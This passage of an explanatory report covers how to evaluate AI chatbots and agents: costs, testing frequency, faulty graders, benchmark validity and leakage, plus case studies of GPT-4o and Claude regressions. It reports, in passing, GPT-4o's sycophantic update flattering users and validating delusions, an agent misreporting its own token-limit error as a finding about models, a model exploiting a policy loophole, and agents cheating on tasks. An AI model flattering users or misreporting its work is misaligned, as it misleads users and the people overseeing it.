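| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $2,270 (Claude 5) | 517 |
| GAIA | $122 (GPT-5.5) | $1,305 (Claude 5) | 165 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $715 (Claude 5) | $935 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 500 |
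| SWT-bench | $460 (GPT-5.5) | $810 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 500 |
| Commit0 | $64 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $674 (Claude 5) | 54 |

At these prices, running SWE-bench Verified with Claude 5 after each of 40 changes would cost $28,600 a month. The cost depends heavily on the model and the surrounding software. In a web-browsing benchmark cited by Hugging Face, one agent cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

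Cost and running time also depend on how long the model reasons. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model costs an average of $6.24 and takes 19.2 minutes per task at its highest reasoning setting, compared with $1.42 and 3.6 minutes at its lowest. A team with 300 tasks of this kind would pay about $1,870 per evaluation at the highest setting and $430 at the lowest.

Testing a model at its lowest effort setting is a useful way to save money only if customers will use that setting too, because scores can differ between settings. On Artificial Analysis's index (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 at the lowest setting and 66 at the highest.

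Teams can reduce computing costs by running fewer tasks. Hugging Face cites research that cut the computing needed for benchmarks made of single questions by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the savings were only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

Shi and colleagues instead stop an agent's run once its outcome is predictable. In one run of 45 steps, the agent made its only correction to the code at step 23 and spent the rest of the time testing. On SWE-bench Verified, their software stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted the outcome of those runs with 95% accuracy. This saved 26% of all steps and changed agents' scores by 1.1 percentage points on average.

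An error of that size matters little when comparing very different agents, but it could hide the effect of a small prompt edit. The method also learns from other agents' past runs on the same tasks, which a company with a private test set may not have.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. This helps teams whose needs stay the same, such as a bank that is happy with last year's performance. But it may not help teams testing the most capable agents. Cottier estimated that thorough, timely evaluation of the newest capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year, because the best results require models to reason for longer.

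### Waiting and upkeep

When tasks can run at the same time, a team can finish an evaluation sooner by paying for more machines. Running 300 tasks one after another, at 19.2 minutes each, would take four days. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours by spreading their work over hundreds of virtual machines.

Checking the results is harder to speed up. METR makes six runs of each task, about 1,000 runs in all, which should take around a day. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people review runs in which the agent may have cheated.

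An evaluation also needs maintenance. Someone has to correct the labels when the bank changes its overdraft fee and add questions when customers start asking about a new product. Model providers can also create work. Kapoor and colleagues report that a change to OpenAI's interface broke several of their agents and that some providers replaced the model behind an address without notice.

Even a well-maintained test set can become too easy. Once a chatbot passes every test, the set can still reveal regressions but not further improvement. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company whose tests at first showed little benefit from a new model because they didn't measure its gains on longer tasks, so Qodo built a new evaluation.

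Anthropic found that upkeep worked best when a dedicated team owned the shared software and product teams wrote most of the tasks. Larger public projects have also had to choose what to work on. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has paused adding new models. According to Hugging Face, the leaderboard's staff are concentrating on reliability instead.

Teams have to weigh these costs against the work an evaluation saves later. Anthropic says that when a better model comes out, teams with an evaluation can upgrade in days, while teams without one can face weeks of testing.

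### How often to evaluate

Suppose the bank releases 40 changes a month, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a regression. The chance of at least one regression by the end of the month is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

A monthly evaluation will therefore usually have at least one regression to detect. By then, the average regression has been live for about 15 days. If it causes a bad reply in 2% of a thousand daily conversations, customers have received about 300 bad replies.

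More frequent evaluation reduces this damage but costs more. Let $C$ be the cost of one evaluation, $r$ the average number of regressions a month and $L$ the monthly cost of leaving one in place. If the bank evaluates every $T$ months, a regression stays live for $T/2$ months on average, so the total monthly cost is

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{rLT}{2}$$

This is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{rL}}$$

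Forty changes a month, each with a 5% risk of causing a regression, produce two regressions a month on average. If each regression costs the bank $6,000 a month in extra support calls and lost business, human grading at $1,500 is worth doing every half month. With code and an LLM judge at $27, the best interval is about two days. The bank will know $L$ only roughly, but because the interval depends on the square root of $L$, an estimate four times too high makes the interval only half as long as it should be.

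The formula assumes that the evaluation finds every regression and that the team fixes each one immediately, so it is a rough guide at best. The team could also run automated grading before each release, which would cost $1,080 for 40 changes and keep the regressions it catches from reaching customers. The price is attractive if the team has good reason to trust the judge.

### Finding the change responsible

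If the monthly evaluation shows a regression, any of the month's 40 changes could be the cause. Bisection finds the cause faster than undoing the changes one at a time. The team tests the version from the middle of the month, which has only the first 20 changes. If the fault is already there, one of those 20 caused it; otherwise, one of the last 20 did. Repeating this on the remaining changes finds a single change in at most six tests.

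Six complete evaluations by human raters would take 180 hours, but the team needs to rerun only the questions whose answers got worse. With six such questions, two raters need 36 minutes for each version and less than four hours for the whole search.

Bisection is less reliable when a fault appears only some of the time. Suppose one question now gets a bad reply in half of its trials. Testing a faulty version once will miss the fault half the time, and the search will then continue among the wrong changes. Testing it five times lowers the chance of a miss to about 3%. If the first change of the month caused the fault, all six tested versions have it, and even with five trials each, the search goes wrong about 17% of the time.

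There may also be several regressions. If each of 40 changes has a 5% chance of causing one, the chance of at least two is about 60%. The team should therefore search for the cause of each failing question separately instead of following the overall pass rate.

Some faults come from a combination of changes. Suppose one edit limits replies to 80 words and a later one requires a legal notice. Each works alone, but together they leave no room for the fee the customer asked about. Bisection identifies only the later edit, although undoing either would fix the fault.

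The search also requires old versions that still behave as they did at the time. Saving every prompt isn't enough if the supplier has since replaced the model or the bank has changed the documents the chatbot retrieves. And if ten edits each made the replies slightly worse, testing any one of them may not show a clear difference. Evaluating after every change avoids most of this searching, although it can still miss small drops in quality.

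### How much testing a change deserves

Changes differ in how much harm they can do, so it would be wasteful to test them all equally. An evaluation is worth running when

$$qL > C + D$$

where $q$ is the chance that the result alters the decision, $L$ is the loss avoided if it does, $C$ is the cost of the evaluation and $D$ is the cost of waiting for it. While the bank waits to release its credit-score fix, for example, the chatbot keeps turning those customers away.

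The value of $q$ is lower than the chance that the change is harmful, because an evaluation can miss the harm and a team can ignore a bad result. If managers will launch on Monday regardless of the score, $q$ is zero for the launch decision. The evaluation may still help the team decide what to fix afterwards.

The invented figures below show how much the answer can vary, leaving aside the cost of waiting.

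| Change | Chance of altering the decision | Loss avoided | Expected benefit | Cost of human grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording for a greeting | 4% | $500 | $20 | $1,500 |
| New model for the bank's chatbot | 20% | $20,000 | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| New prompt for clinical reports | 0.8% | $5 million | $40,000 | $15,000 |

If the new greeting annoys customers, the bank will hear about it within days and can restore the old one in minutes, so a quick check is enough. Even the $27 automated evaluation costs slightly more than it is worth for this edit alone. Changing the model can affect every reply, so it justifies the 30 hours of human grading.

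Anthropic recommends running automated evaluations on every change to an agent, running A/B tests for significant changes and reading some transcripts every week. It suggests systematic human studies mainly for checking LLM judges and assessing subjective qualities. An A/B test can take days or weeks, so few teams could run one for every edit.

A budget can also limit which options a team compares. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) treats choosing a software engineering agent as a decision made with a fixed budget for trial runs. It uses 58,197 records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to simulate different ways of spending that budget, and warns that inconsistent cost accounting can distort comparisons between agents.

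The clinical case in the table concerns software that drafts reports from doctors' notes. If a draft leaves out the "not" in "not allergic to penicillin", the patient may get a less suitable drug, but leaving it out of "do not give penicillin" could kill the patient, and restoring the old prompt won't undo that. The $15,000 pays two doctors $150 an hour each to check 300 reports, with each doctor spending ten minutes on every report. The table assumes a 1% chance that the new prompt causes such a fault and an 80% chance that the doctors find it.

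If the fault affects only one report in a thousand, a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of containing it. The expected benefit then falls to about $13,000, less than the evaluation costs, even though the possible harm is just as severe. The team would do better to choose notes full of negations, drug names and doses, where such a mistake is more likely to appear, and to have a program flag any "not" missing from the draft.

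## What formal scores miss

The bank's 300-question evaluation can produce the same pass rate every time and still mislead the team. Adding questions reduces chance error, but it doesn't help if the questions test the wrong thing, the grader rejects good replies, or the team has already tuned the prompt to those questions.

### When a score measures something else

Most benchmarks are named after a construct, such as reasoning or safety, but their scores count correct answers to particular tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a score provides evidence about the construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark designers address construct validity. They collected 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, filtered them with keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review 445 papers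 that introduced or substantially modified a benchmark.

| What the designers did | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
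| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Even a definition doesn't always settle what a score means, because researchers define some qualities, such as harmlessness, in different ways. Such qualities accounted for 47.8% of the definitions that designers gave. The choice of tasks can also narrow a score's meaning. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from exams that ban calculators, where examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with. A high score on these questions is a poor guide to how a model handles larger numbers.

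The review shows how rarely designers check validity. It doesn't show how many benchmarks are invalid, because a benchmark with no stated justification may still be valid. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, since agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out many benchmarks that AI companies publish themselves.

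Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks whose rankings they could not rely on and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing should put the models in a similar order. The researchers measured the similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other.

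One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. A typical question describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the description. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. To find out which of the two matters more, the researchers calculated

$$\overline{|\rho|}_{\text{reasoning}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{bias}}$$

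where each term is the average strength of the correlation between BBQ's accuracy score and the other benchmarks of that kind. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy had more in common with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This matters because companies that release models often report no other measure of bias. A company could improve its model's reasoning, see the BBQ score rise and conclude that the model had become less biased.

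In another fairness benchmark, a model uses details such as age, race, sex and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The score depends on how much the predictions differ between groups. A model whose predictions reflect actual income inequality more accurately may therefore score worse.

The grading method also affected the rankings. Benchmarks that used LLM judges ranked models similarly even when they were supposed to measure different things. In one analysis, whether two benchmarks both used LLM judges predicted how similar their rankings were, but whether they were supposed to measure the same thing did not. When the researchers also separated multiple-choice questions from free responses, benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing did have more similar rankings, but sharing a format had about twice the effect.

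Correlations alone can't prove that a benchmark is invalid. Generally capable models tend to do well on everything, so scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlate even if the benchmarks measure different abilities, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this effect. "Bias" may also cover several largely unrelated qualities. The case against BBQ accuracy is stronger because its questions also show how poor reasoning leads to a wrong answer. The same correlation test supported OR-Bench, a benchmark of needless refusals, which correlated much more strongly with other such benchmarks than with any ability the researchers tested.

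The bank can check its own score more directly by having support staff compare replies from two versions of the chatbot without knowing the scores. If they don't usually prefer the higher-scoring version, the score is missing something they care about.

### Faulty tasks and graders

A benchmark can test the right ability and still grade it wrongly. Anthropic describes an airline-booking task in τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark, that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result better for the customer than the required solution, but an airline may not want its chatbot looking for loopholes in its rules. Whether the failing grade was wrong depends on whether the benchmark was supposed to measure help for the customer or compliance with the policy.

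Other mistakes are easier to identify. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found that some tasks require an agent to write a script but don't specify where to save it. If the tests check only one location, an agent that saves a correct script elsewhere fails.

Benchmarks built from real software projects are prone to this kind of mismatch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the task descriptions and tests come from developers who were working together, often with a lot of discussion. The developers wrote their tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different change that solves the same problem. The description may also leave out information an agent needs.

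Benchmark users can't assume that someone has already found such faults. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on new benchmark reviews by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress. Epoch rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and four others did not provide enough information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are across benchmarks.

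Grading errors also make real improvements harder to see. Suppose a share $p$ of the bank's replies are good, and the grader wrongly rejects a share $\beta$ of good replies and wrongly accepts a share $\alpha$ of bad ones. The measured pass rate is

$$(1-\beta)p + \alpha(1-p)$$

If $\beta$ is 5% and $\alpha$ is 20%, a chatbot with 85% good replies gets a pass rate of 83.75%, and one with 90% good replies gets 87.5%. The pass rates differ by only 3.75 points, although the true difference is five, so the bank needs more questions to detect it.

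This calculation assumes that the grader makes the same errors with both versions. A more capable system may find more unusual solutions, as Opus 4.5 did, and a rigid grader would reject more of its good work, so the better system can get the lower score.

Teams can find some of these faults without reading everything. Anthropic says that if a leading model fails all 100 trials of a task, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. OpenAI says that flaws in evaluations have become easier to detect as models have improved. Overly lenient graders are harder to catch because nobody has a reason to investigate a run of passes.

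### Scores that move for the wrong reason

A score can also rise or fall because of a change in how the team runs or grades the test. Suppose the bank's grader looks for fees written in numerals, so it fails 20 replies from the old prompt that give the correct fee in words. If the new prompt produces numerals instead, the pass rate rises by 6.7 points, even though customers get the same information as before.

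Software settings can have larger effects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave several models real tasks from its own work, including a pilot experiment on other models. In that experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output tokens too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. With a higher limit, more of the same models' runs would have finished. People who run evaluations can easily make the same mistake.

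Desai and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not, so models in their study were less likely to answer in the format the graders expected. On four benchmarks that required free responses to match the reference answer exactly, the average correlation with HELM's rankings was only 0.25, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both studies, but the researchers considered the problem serious enough to leave the four benchmarks out of their main analysis.

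The bank can rerun the old prompt whenever it changes the test software. If the old prompt's score also rises by six points, the new prompt didn't cause the increase. The team should also count empty, cut-off and unreadable replies separately from wrong ones, because a jump in unusable replies usually comes from a problem with the test setup.

### Passing tests and producing usable work

Even a grader that works as intended may check only part of what users need. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 issues from open-source software projects. For each issue, an agent proposes a code change, called a patch, which succeeds if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the patch before deciding whether to merge it into the code.

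For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. (A PR, or pull request, is a request to merge a patch.) The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Without knowing whether a person or an AI had written a patch, the maintainers said whether they would merge it and, if not, why.

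Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' merge rates by this figure, so a merge rate of 34% would be adjusted to 50%.

METR estimates that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency. The merge rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test score with this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code, and some did not fix the problem at all.

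The opposite error seems to have been rare. Maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers normally revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. It expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers were judging patches for old issues, without the automated checks they usually have. More recent models may do better.

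METR's data are less clear about whether the gap is growing. The adjusted merge rate rose more slowly than the test score by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no growth.

Comparing AI output with professional work sets an even higher standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on a benchmark of freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether an AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%.

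Both studies used fixed tasks, stated standards and human graders, so both are formal evaluations. They give teams good reason to choose a grader that reflects how people will use the work, but they don't show that teams should give up on scores. They also suggest a compromise for the bank, in which code grades fees and formats in every evaluation and support staff read a random sample of the passing replies and decide which ones they would send to a customer.

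### What a total score can hide

A model can get a high overall score and still fall short on real work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including these two from Anthropic and OpenAI, which lead the index. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

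In an earlier round in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the best results on Epoch's tasks, averaging 65% each. Lee gives their index scores as 164 and 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index was a fair guide to how the two models compared on these tasks, but it could not show that both fell short.

Models probably do better on benchmarks than at real work partly because benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1, for instance, had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow but produced a chart with far too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple, clear one.

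Combining scores from different fields can also hide a difference between models. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but Lee reports that it was behind on software engineering, 164 to 167. A company choosing a coding agent would have done better to ignore the overall ranking.

The hand grades have their own limitations. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one organization, so different tasks could change the results considerably. Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, which lowered the average. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on a grading list, some of which were easier than others, but Epoch would have rejected or revised all of it.

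A test that has become too easy also hides differences between models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models explore and solve unfamiliar environments.

### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

Test questions that appear in a model's training data can raise its score without making it more capable. Suppose a model can answer 70% of the questions in a benchmark by itself, but 20% of the questions were in its training data and it has memorized all of those answers. If the leaked questions are no easier than the rest, its expected score is

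$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.76$$

The extra six points would disappear on a new set of questions.

Models have done significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues consider this a likely sign that test questions leaked into the training data, and they say leakage probably contributed to the increase in scores over the years. Leakage can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of text that may contain published test questions. The risk is higher when designers reuse exams or older benchmarks instead of writing new questions.

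Scores can become inflated even if no question leaks. When many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the methods that raise its score. Bean and colleagues point out that the surviving methods gradually become specialized for that benchmark. The same selection effect makes the top-scoring of ten equally good prompts look better than it is, but here it happens across a whole field over several years. Hong and colleagues compare some models to high school students who have learned how to take the SAT.

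The bank's private questions are much less likely to be in a model's training data, but its developers can still leak them. A developer might notice a test question that the chatbot fails, write an ideal reply and put both into the system prompt as an example. The chatbot will then probably pass that question, whether or not it has improved on similar ones.

Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and putting a canary string in the published files. A canary string is a distinctive piece of text that makes it easier to find out whether the files have ended up in training data. Designers can also generate new questions regularly. A lower score on the new questions is hard to interpret if they are more difficult than the old ones, so someone has to compare the difficulty of the two sets, for example by giving both to people who have seen neither.

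### Averages that hide a group of customers

The bank's new prompt improved 15 replies and made 6 worse, raising the pass rate from 87% to 90%. Suppose 30 of the 300 questions came from customers writing in a second language, and all 6 worse replies went to them.

| Questions from | Number | Passes with old prompt | Passes with new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers writing in a second language | 30 | 21 (70%) | 15 (50%) |
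| Other customers | 270 | 240 (89%) | 255 (94%) |
| All customers | 300 | 261 (87%) | 270 (90%) |

The overall rate improved while the chatbot became much worse for one customer in ten. An average across different kinds of request can also hide a decline in one of them. Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores for refusing harmful requests tended to have low scores for answering harmless ones. The average of those two scores could stay the same while a model became far more cautious.

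Reporting each group separately solves part of the problem, but the samples are small. For 15 passes out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 33% to 67%. The six changes are more informative because they are all in the same direction. If the two prompts were equally good for this group, that would happen only about 3% of the time.

That figure would be misleading if the team had searched 20 groups for a problem. Even if the new prompt harmed none of them, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag at least one about 64% of the time, assuming the groups don't overlap. The team should choose the groups it cares about beforehand and collect enough questions from each. If it finds an unexpected problem in another group, it can retest that group with new questions.

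### Whether benchmarks can be repaired

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, believes they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He has studied both what went wrong with benchmarks and why they led to progress anyway.

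Quanta Magazine gives the example of ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. In 2012, a neural network with eight layers did far better on it than competing programs, which set off a surge of interest in such networks. The result was valuable because it showed which method worked best, and that didn't require the score to measure exactly how well a computer can see.

A ranking can be right even when errors make the scores unreliable. If a strict grader takes five points off every model, the order stays the same. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities ranked models fairly consistently, which suggests that they can at least separate strong models from weak ones. But rankings on several kinds of safety benchmark often differed. METR says that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

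Rankings are less dependable when the scores are close. In METR's data, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 60, 61 and 63 patches that passed the tests, yet GPT-5's patches had substantially worse code quality than those from the Anthropic models. The bank has a similar problem when it compares two prompts for the same model, because the scores usually differ so little that a minor grading fault can decide which prompt wins.

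Some repairs are fairly easy. Bean and colleagues provide a checklist for designers that covers definitions, choice of tasks, leakage and error analysis. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, but they have published their data, so the designer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings with much less computing. Even a well-designed benchmark of bias can't satisfy everyone, though, if people disagree about what counts as bias.

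### What reading transcripts can reveal

Reading transcripts is a good way to find some of these faults and almost useless for others.

| Fault | What a reader is likely to see | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty task or grader | A good reply with a failing grade | A second reader, if the criterion is unclear |
| Faulty test software | Empty replies, cut-off runs or error messages | Running the old version again |
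| Unusable work with a passing grade | Poor quality, if the reader knows the job | Review by people who would use the work |
| Score that measures the wrong thing | Often nothing, since each grade may be correct | Comparison with other evidence about the construct |
| Leaked questions | Usually nothing, since a memorized answer can look like a reasoned one | New questions of similar difficulty |
| Badly served group | Some bad replies, but no clear pattern | Separate results for each group |

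A transcript contains only what happened on one question, so it can show that a grader rejected a correct fee, but not that the test set has too few questions about fees. It can sometimes reveal leakage, for example if an agent mentions that it recognizes the benchmark, but an agent may also have memorized the answer without saying so.

It also matters which transcripts a team reads. Teams often start with failures because they want to know what to fix. Reading failures can reveal good replies that the grader rejected, but not bad replies that it accepted. Suppose 27 of the 270 passing replies in the bank's evaluation are actually bad. Someone who reads all 30 failures will find none of them, but reading 20 random passing replies gives about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

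## Releases where the two kinds of evidence disagreed

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three episodes in which people thought a system had got worse although its scores looked fine, and the people turned out to be right. In OpenAI's case, the company's own testers had doubts before the launch. In Anthropic's two cases, customers complained afterwards.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

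On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training uses to make some responses more likely than others. These ratings can favor agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

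Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. The small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. In hands-on testing, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured it.

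The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few subjective doubts. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model responded well. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and it began rolling back the update the next day. By then, according to VentureBeat (2025), users were widely reporting that ChatGPT supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

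The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to earn. A model that has learned to win approval by agreeing with people should do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are good for them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

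OpenAI later concluded that the testers had sensed a problem its metrics missed, but their remarks were too vague to show what was wrong. For example, a team that responded to a complaint about tone by making the model more formal might have left it just as likely to agree with users.

OpenAI then adopted a rule that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. The rule doesn't specify how many testers have to object or how sure they have to be. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which interested users could try a model early and give direct feedback.

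### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), these reports were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company began to investigate in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the systems that run its models.

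Starting on August 5, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. According to McAllister's postmortem, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the misrouting was concentrated in particular conversations. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

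Another fault, introduced on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or syntax errors in code.

The last fault affected the random selection of each token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and this method sometimes missed the most likely one. An earlier workaround had hidden the problem until August 26, when Anthropic removed it, believing that the cause had been fixed. The same prompt could then work on one attempt and fail on the next, so an engineer who tried a prompt from a complaint could easily have seen nothing wrong.

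Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still pass the task. The evaluations were also not sensitive enough, and Anthropic was not running them continuously on the live service. Even 300 random requests to the live service would have included only two or three misrouted ones in early August, compared with about 48 during the worst hour.

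The complaints were confusing too, because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When negative reports rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults.

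Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, but the fix did not reach every platform until September 18. The company also developed more sensitive evaluations, arranged to run them continuously on the live service, added tests for unexpected characters and started building better tools for investigating feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. A unit test could compare the approximate method with an exact one, but it might still have missed this fault, which came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

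### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code customers complained for about six weeks in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes made to the product while the underlying models stayed the same.

| Change | Released | Evidence before release | Effect | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | Evaluations showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | April 7 |
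| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | April 10 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | No regressions in several weeks of testing | Lower coding quality | April 20 |

Evaluations had shown a small loss at the lower effort setting. Anthropic thought the loss was worth the shorter waits, since at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Users disagreed, and Anthropic added notices telling them how to raise the setting, but most kept the default. A team that looked only at users' settings might have taken this for approval, but complaints showed that many customers wanted a higher default.

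Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can take account of why it made each edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was meant to delete the older reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The bug probably also explains why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

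The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Even staff who tried the public version missed it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Informal use was no better than formal testing at finding the bug, because employees were not using the product under the same conditions as customers.

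Anthropic wanted to make its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy, so it added limits to the system prompt of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. The evaluations it ran before release showed no regression. In a later investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the word limits for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, and Anthropic removed the limits.

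Anthropic did not publish the number of questions or an error bar for that result. If it ran many evaluations, one score could have dropped by chance. The same drop in two models makes this less likely, though the two results aren't fully independent if both models answered the same questions. But removing a line from a prompt takes very little effort, so Anthropic did not need strong proof to justify it.

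Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had started investigating complaints in early March. As in 2025, it found them hard to distinguish from normal variation, and at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some customers canceled their subscriptions and felt that the company had blamed them for the problems.

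### What would have caught the faults earlier

| | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Some testers, vaguely, then users | Users | Users |
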